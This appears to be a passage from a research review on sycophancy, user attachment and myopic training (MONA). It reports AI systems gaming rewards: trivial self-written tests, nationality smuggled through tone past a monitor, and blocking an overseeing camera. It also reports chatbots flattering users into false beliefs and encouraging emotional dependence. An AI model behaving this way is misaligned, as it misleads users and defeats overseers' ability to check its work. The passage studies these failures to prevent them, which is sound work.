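4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each piece of evidence changes the simulated user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so she goes from 50% to over 99% confidence in the false belief once she has seen twelve more pieces for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues count this as a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 simulated conversations for each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and significantly more common with one that was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the users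 became convinced of the falsehood.

Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still choose which truths to mention. When the user voices the false belief, an impartial chatbot gives her evidence for it 40% of the time. A truthful sycophant can do so whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports that belief, which happens 64% of the time.

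Warning users also helps only partly. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to estimate how often it is. She is much less likely to spiral, but the risk remains above the baseline when between 10% and 50% of replies are sycophantic. Above that range, she notices the pattern more easily and stops trusting the chatbot. Truthful sycophancy is harder to notice than invented evidence and more dangerous for these users.

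The chatbot in this model supports one statement at a time, without planning to convince anyone. The spiral arises because each reply affects what the user says next, so setting γ to 0 would not prevent it. A longer horizon would help only if harm from the false belief lowered some later reward.

These are simulations of ideal reasoners with parameters the researchers chose, so we can't use them to estimate how often real people spiral. They do show that spiraling doesn't require careless thinking by the user.

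### Growing attachment to an assistant

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how existing assistants respond over a conversation to a user who is becoming attached to them. A language model played four users, including a student who lives alone and a recently widowed retiree. In some conditions the user increasingly treated the assistant as a person, expressed affection for it or relied on it in place of other people. In others the user did all three, and in a control condition the user did none of them. The 800 conversations ran up to 12 turns and used eight models that were free in April 2026.

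Claude Sonnet 4, which played the users, also scored every reply from 0 (maintaining a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the user). With all three kinds of pressure together, six of the eight models, all but the two Claude models, scored significantly higher than in the control condition. The table shows how much the scores changed per turn under this combined pressure.

| Model | Accepting human qualities | Returning affection | Encouraging dependence |
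|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 nano | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.34 | +0.31 | +0.16 |
| Grok, older fast version | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.17 |

A model that gains 0.34 points per turn moves one point up the scale in about three turns. In a separate 36-turn trial run, the older Grok model was eventually calling the user "my beloved".

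The users were also escalating, so the rise does not prove that the models drift on their own. The scores also depend on the judge. When a second judge, GPT-5.2, scored the same conversations, only four of the eight models showed a significant increase under combined pressure. In 24 comparisons of a single kind of pressure with the control condition, the two judges reached different conclusions in ten and found effects in opposite directions in seven. They ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the differences.

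Models from the same company behaved alike regardless of size, so Singh and colleagues infer that post-training matters more than scale. The benchmark can't show which part of post-training is responsible, and none of the comparisons varied the reward's timing or horizon.

### The case for training one step at a time

One way to stop an assistant from learning to change its user for later reward is to give each action no credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) does this, so the assistant gains nothing now from making the user easier to please next week. The assistant can still be useful at long tasks because each action's reward includes the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that MONA gives the learner an incentive to influence only the current step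 and its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also creates an incentive to control every later step.

In their programming experiment, for example, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The code's score, also from 0 to 1, depended on how many of the tests it passed. The test score counted a tenth as much as the code score.

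Suppose the easy tests and thorough tests are all correct, and the model's code passes every easy test but only 60% of the thorough ones.

| What the test-writing step is credited with | Easy tests | Thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test score and later code score (ordinary training) | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 |
| Test score only (MONA) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because they make the next step easier. Under MONA, easy and harder tests score the same, so training doesn't push the model towards easy ones. In ten training runs with each method, Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same right answer, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA-trained models earned less reward in training, but their code did better on high-quality tests that neither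 method had used. MONA achieved this with the same scores as ordinary training and without anyone having to detect the cheating.

### What MONA gives up

In a second experiment, MONA scored lower than ordinary training on measured performance. The model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and never triggered the monitor. MONA's decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality, and nobody should want the extra accuracy that came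 from using it.

In other tasks the loss would be real. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go-playing program AlphaGo made in 2016, which experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who thinks a move is a mistake will not approve it, so MONA would be unlikely to teach it. MONA would provably find the best strategy if the approval were perfect, and it does at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects what that expert could achieve from each position. But an assistant trained with MONA may also fail to give good advice that its overseer can't recognise as good. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour they thought people could still catch and correct.

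A moderate horizon could work even when approval is noisy, but developers would have to find the right length. In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole but could earn extra reward by first blocking the camera that watched the hole. When approval was accurate, a one-step horizon was enough for the agent to do the task properly. When approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed at all, but it blocked the camera if the horizon was too long.

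The benefits also depend on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, an unchanging copy of the model made the decision, and approval for the rewritten application depended on how that decision turned out. The model again learned to pass on nationality, even though it was still training one step at a time. By this reasoning, CollabLLM offers little protection even though its learner is also myopic, because it scores each reply by simulating the rest of the conversation. If the simulated user can be flattered in a later turn, a reply that sets up that flattery scores higher. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up in the same grid world that uses learned approval, describes how MONA can turn into ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on outcomes.

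### The dispute between Ngo and Rohin Shah

In 2020, five years before MONA, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training has major drawbacks and no clear safety benefit. Rohin Shah, later MONA's senior author, disagreed with him in the discussion.

Ngo argues that myopic training is harder to supervise because it's much harder to predict whether an action will work than to see whether it did. If an assistant sends an email, a supervisor in ordinary training can give it a reward of 0, wait for the reply, and then reward or penalise the result. In myopic training, the supervisor has to judge the email before anyone has replied. To teach an AI to play Go this way, the supervisor would have to understand how good each move is, whereas ordinary training needs only the final result of the game.

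He also argued that the difference between the two kinds of training is partly a matter of bookkeeping. For any set of approvals, there is a reward that makes a far-sighted learner choose the same actions:

reward = approval of this action − γ × highest approval available at the next step

Suppose an action has an approval of 1.4 and leads to a situation where the best action has an approval of 1. At γ = 0.9, the equivalent reward is 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5. A far-sighted learner adds 0.9, the discounted value of the next step, and gets 1.4 again. If the approvals favour manipulation, myopic training will teach it too.

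In his view, one-step training also doesn't protect the supervisor from manipulation over many steps. He imagined an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict where the book is going. Teaching the AI to plan a good novel requires predicting this in enough detail that the supervisor may be swayed by the propaganda in the process.

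Shah accepted that perfect approval and perfect reward are interchangeable, and that myopic training need not produce a model that thinks only one step ahead. His argument concerns feedback that is slightly wrong. Under ordinary training, a small mistake in the reward can make an extreme strategy worthwhile, because the learner looks for ways to reach situations where the mistake gives it extra reward. A small mistake in approval is much less likely to do this, since a person would have to approve of the individual steps. In his example, a boat-racing program earned more points by going in circles than by finishing the race, but a person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

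Ngo replied that a supervisor who can spot a bad step can also penalise it in ordinary training. He added that approval is useful only if it reflects consequences, and that a supervisor who approves whatever leads to good consequences will also approve of gaining power when that helps. He and Shah agreed that their main disagreement was whether people can judge an action without estimating its results. Shah thought they could, since people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. He also expected other AI systems to help supervisors judge actions they could not assess alone.

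The later experiments support parts of both arguments. MONA prevented cheating that the overseer could not detect, as Shah's argument would suggest. The cheating came back when approval closely tracked outcomes, which fits Ngo's warning that accurate supervision restores the old incentives. None of the experiments involved personal advice or a user whose preferences could change.

### Does an overseer's forecast escape human error?

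An overseer who judges advice in advance makes the same kinds of mistakes as any other rater giving foresight feedback. MONA limits what the assistant can gain from errors in the overseer's forecasts, but it doesn't make those forecasts more accurate.

Suppose an overseer overrates one kind of reassuring reply by 0.2. A myopic learner gives that reply whenever a better one's true advantage is less than 0.2. A learner with γ = 0.9 may also steer the user into needing reassurance at every later turn, if it can. The later errors would then be worth up to 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 1.8, so the learner would accept a reply up to 1.8 points worse now to bring that about. This is Shah's argument applied to advice, and it favours short horizons when raters make occasional mistakes and the assistant can influence what happens next.

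A longer horizon matters much less if the overseer makes the same mistake at every turn. An overseer who always prefers agreement will reward it each time, so the assistant can exploit that without planning ahead. The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model is an example. An overseer other than the user helps in one respect, because flattering the user doesn't flatter the overseer. But the overseer still reads the reply, and Farquhar and colleagues note that a MONA-trained agent still has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is. Asking the assistant to explain its advice first may strengthen that incentive.

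Farquhar and colleagues also disagree with the hindsight method that Liang and colleagues tested in their simulated shop. They argue that for future systems more capable than people, it would be safer to use forecasts and deal with sycophancy separately, for instance by giving overseers better help. Hindsight feedback stops raters from rewarding a false claim once the result exposes it, whereas MONA is meant to address plans in which early steps corrupt later judgements. Under such a plan, a rater who has seen the result may be judging what those early steps were designed to produce.

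Developers could check an overseer's forecasts against what happened to earlier users. That would expose some errors, such as a habit of overrating bold career moves. But if they used the results to correct the approvals, training would again depend partly on outcomes.
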